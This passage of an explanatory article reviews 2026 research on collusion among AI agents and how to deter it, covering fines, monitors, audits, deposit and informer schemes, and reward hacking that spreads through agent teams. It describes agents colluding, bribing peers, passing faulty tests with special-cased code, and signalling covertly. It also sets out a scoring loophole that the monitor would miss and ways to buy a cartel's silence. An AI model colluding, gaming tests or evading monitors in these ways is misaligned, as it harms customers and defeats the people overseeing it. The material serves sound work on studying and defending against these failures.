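The system with fines lowered the average score in all six combinations. The written ban had mixed effects, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. But firms still tried to collude despite the fines. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

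The size of the fines probably mattered. In the example above, dividing the market adds $356 a round to each firm's profit, while even the lowest fine rate takes $630 of the $1,800. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model fined firms that competed on price, but the fines were generally only a few percent of profit and had little effect on collusion.

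The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which also advised firms to diversify. A group that received the same notices but paid no fines would have shown what the fines added.

The scoring also has a loophole. Suppose each firm makes 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other. Total output is 60 units per product, as in the divided market, so customers still pay $70. Each firm earns $1,580, more than it would by competing. Yet the score is 0, because specialisation and concentration are both slightly below their competitive levels. The monitor uses similar measures, so it would probably miss this arrangement too. Total profit fell by 16% compared with the market without rules, but the fines account for part of that drop, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

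*Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that such experiments intervene while collusion is still forming. Fines may be less effective against an established cartel.

### How large a fine has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their design on a version of the attack condition in which colluding itself costs nothing. A fine then deters collusion if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from colluding.

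Suppose collusion earns an agent an extra 40 a round. If the operator catches the agent 10% of the time, the fine must exceed 40 ÷ 0.10 = 400 to make collusion unprofitable. At a detection rate of 2%, it must exceed 40 ÷ 0.02 = 2,000. The operator takes an average of 10 rounds to catch the agent at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one, so by then the agent has earned an average of 400 or 2,000 from collusion.

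If the operator can seize only a deposit of 500, it has to catch the agent more than 8% of the time to deter it, so a detection rate of 10% is enough but 2% is not. Even catching the agent every time won't deter it if the penalty is smaller than the gain, as with the $1,800 penalty in the Ethereum theft.

In the divided market, fines based on profit can take at most $1,800 from a firm in a round, so fines alone deter it only if the firm is fined in at least one round in five. Suspension adds to the penalty, because missing five rounds costs a firm about $7,200 in competitive profit.

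A fixed fine also gives a cartel no reason to moderate its prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2005 model by the economist J. E. Harrington in which fixed fines alone don't change the price the cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

### Auditing what agents say and what they do

The chance of detection depends on what the auditor examines. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited teams of agents with a common goal, such as scheduling hospital patients or dividing up software tasks. They compared teams in which two members had a private channel with teams that had only a public one.

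The researchers measured actions and messages separately. For actions, they compared the pair's average regret with the rest of the team's. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned given the others' choices. If the pair's regret averages 2 points and the rest of the team's averages 5, the pair has an advantage of 3. For messages, a language model rated signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

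| | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instructions to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The increases for the 11 models in the top row are weak evidence that agents collude without instructions, because random variation would produce 11 or more increases about one time in three even if the channel had no effect. The pair may also have done better because it could communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

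The audit gives a stronger reason to check both messages and actions. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then acted harmlessly, so an operator that fined agents for their messages would punish them for plans they didn't carry out. Agents can also benefit themselves and harm their team without writing anything suspicious.

Collusion fell significantly when the researchers audited the private channel, and also when they had agents' claims verified. But the method requires the auditor to know which agents might be working together and what a good result for the whole team would be, and a market operator often knows neither.

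### When the colluders are software

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how methods authorities use against human cartels might work on AI agents.

| Method | Use against companies | Complication with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | A developer can redeploy a slightly modified agent under a new name |
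| Leniency for informers | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Agents may make false reports or take turns colluding and informing |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids and public tenders for suspicious patterns | Agents with similar training may act alike without colluding |
| Market design | Sealed bids keep a cartel from seeing immediately which member undercut it | Agents may signal through the timing or order of their actions |

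A fine can have little deterrent effect if an agent can return under a new name. In the example with a 2% detection rate, the agent earns 2,000 on average before it loses its deposit of 500. Its owner can then pay another 500 and start a copy, which reduces the net profit only from 40 to 30 a round.

Restarting an agent can also erase what it has learned. Idowu and colleagues describe simulated pricing programs that colluded less as the penalty in their training grew, and almost stopped colluding when it was large. A copy saved before that training would still collude. A fine on the owner avoids both problems, if the operator can identify the owner.

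### Paying agents to inform on each other

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of deposits and informer rewards on agents that control robots. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and an agent that reports a cartel before the cartel does any damage receives the other members' deposits. If five agents collude and each has deposited 1,000, the informer receives 4,000. Informers also put up a second deposit, which they lose if the accused agents don't behave as reported. Cryptographic signatures hide the informer's identity.

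In the simulations, ten agents competed for 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. Two to five of them colluded by monopolising tasks or physically blocking the others. When two agents blocked the rest, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%, but it returned to 70.5% with an informer.

Without deposits, the models always colluded. With randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring all three models' collusion rates close to zero. Removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. When the researchers removed the reward instead, DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000.

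The researchers recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, more than a quarter of the roughly 7,000 that an honest agent earned in a whole run. Their mathematical guarantee requires far more, possibly 50,000, because two colluders who took all 1,000 tasks could earn up to 50,000 each, and an informer in a cartel of two receives only one deposit. The models were therefore more cautious than an attacker who calculated the payoffs would be.

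Liu and colleagues put an adversary's chance of identifying an anonymous informer at one in ten, but in a cartel of two, the member that didn't inform knows who did. And if one owner controls all five colluders, that owner has no incentive to report, because a report would only move the owner's money from four accounts to the fifth.

The researchers also ran a small test with two real robot arms and a robot car. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its earnings to block the other arm, and the car started an auction for its help. With the scheme, the agents said they wouldn't collude.

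### Cheating that spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents react to a teammate's cheating. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. If the test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, an agent could cheat by writing code that returned 5 for exactly that input. The instructions prohibited this and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete.

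Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. This is probably because agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

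Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record the first time.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of cheaters reached 30% after three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Warnings worked much better if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unmarked, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

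Relying on peers to enforce rules is risky, because peers have to see misconduct to report it, and seeing it can lead them to cheat too. A system that needs most of its members to be honest can't assume that honest members will stay honest. It is safer to use reviewers who don't do the same work, and to accept code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

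How easily cheating spreads depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the 94% figure may not hold for other models. None of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the large networks cheated.

### Attackers who are paid to adapt

No real money was at stake in any of these experiments, but the failures probably carry over to real markets. Written bans didn't work and cheating spread even though nobody paid the agents to break the rules, and payment would give them more reason to cheat.

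The successes are less certain. The rules in the Cournot market are public, the thresholds are fixed, and each firm learns every round whether the monitor has caught it. Someone with millions at stake could simulate the market thousands of times and find a strategy like the 38–22 split before entering the real one. Keeping the thresholds secret would slow this down, but would also make it harder for honest firms to know how to comply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game the thresholds, and they chose the fine levels after trial runs in the same kind of market. Neither firm in the experiment could leave and return under another name, either.

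Rewards for informers have a similar weakness, because an outsider can outbid them. If informing on a cartel of five pays 4,000, an outsider who stands to gain 100,000 from the collusion can promise each member 5,000 for staying silent and still keep 75,000. Liu and colleagues accept that their scheme may be less effective when agents can coordinate outside the system.
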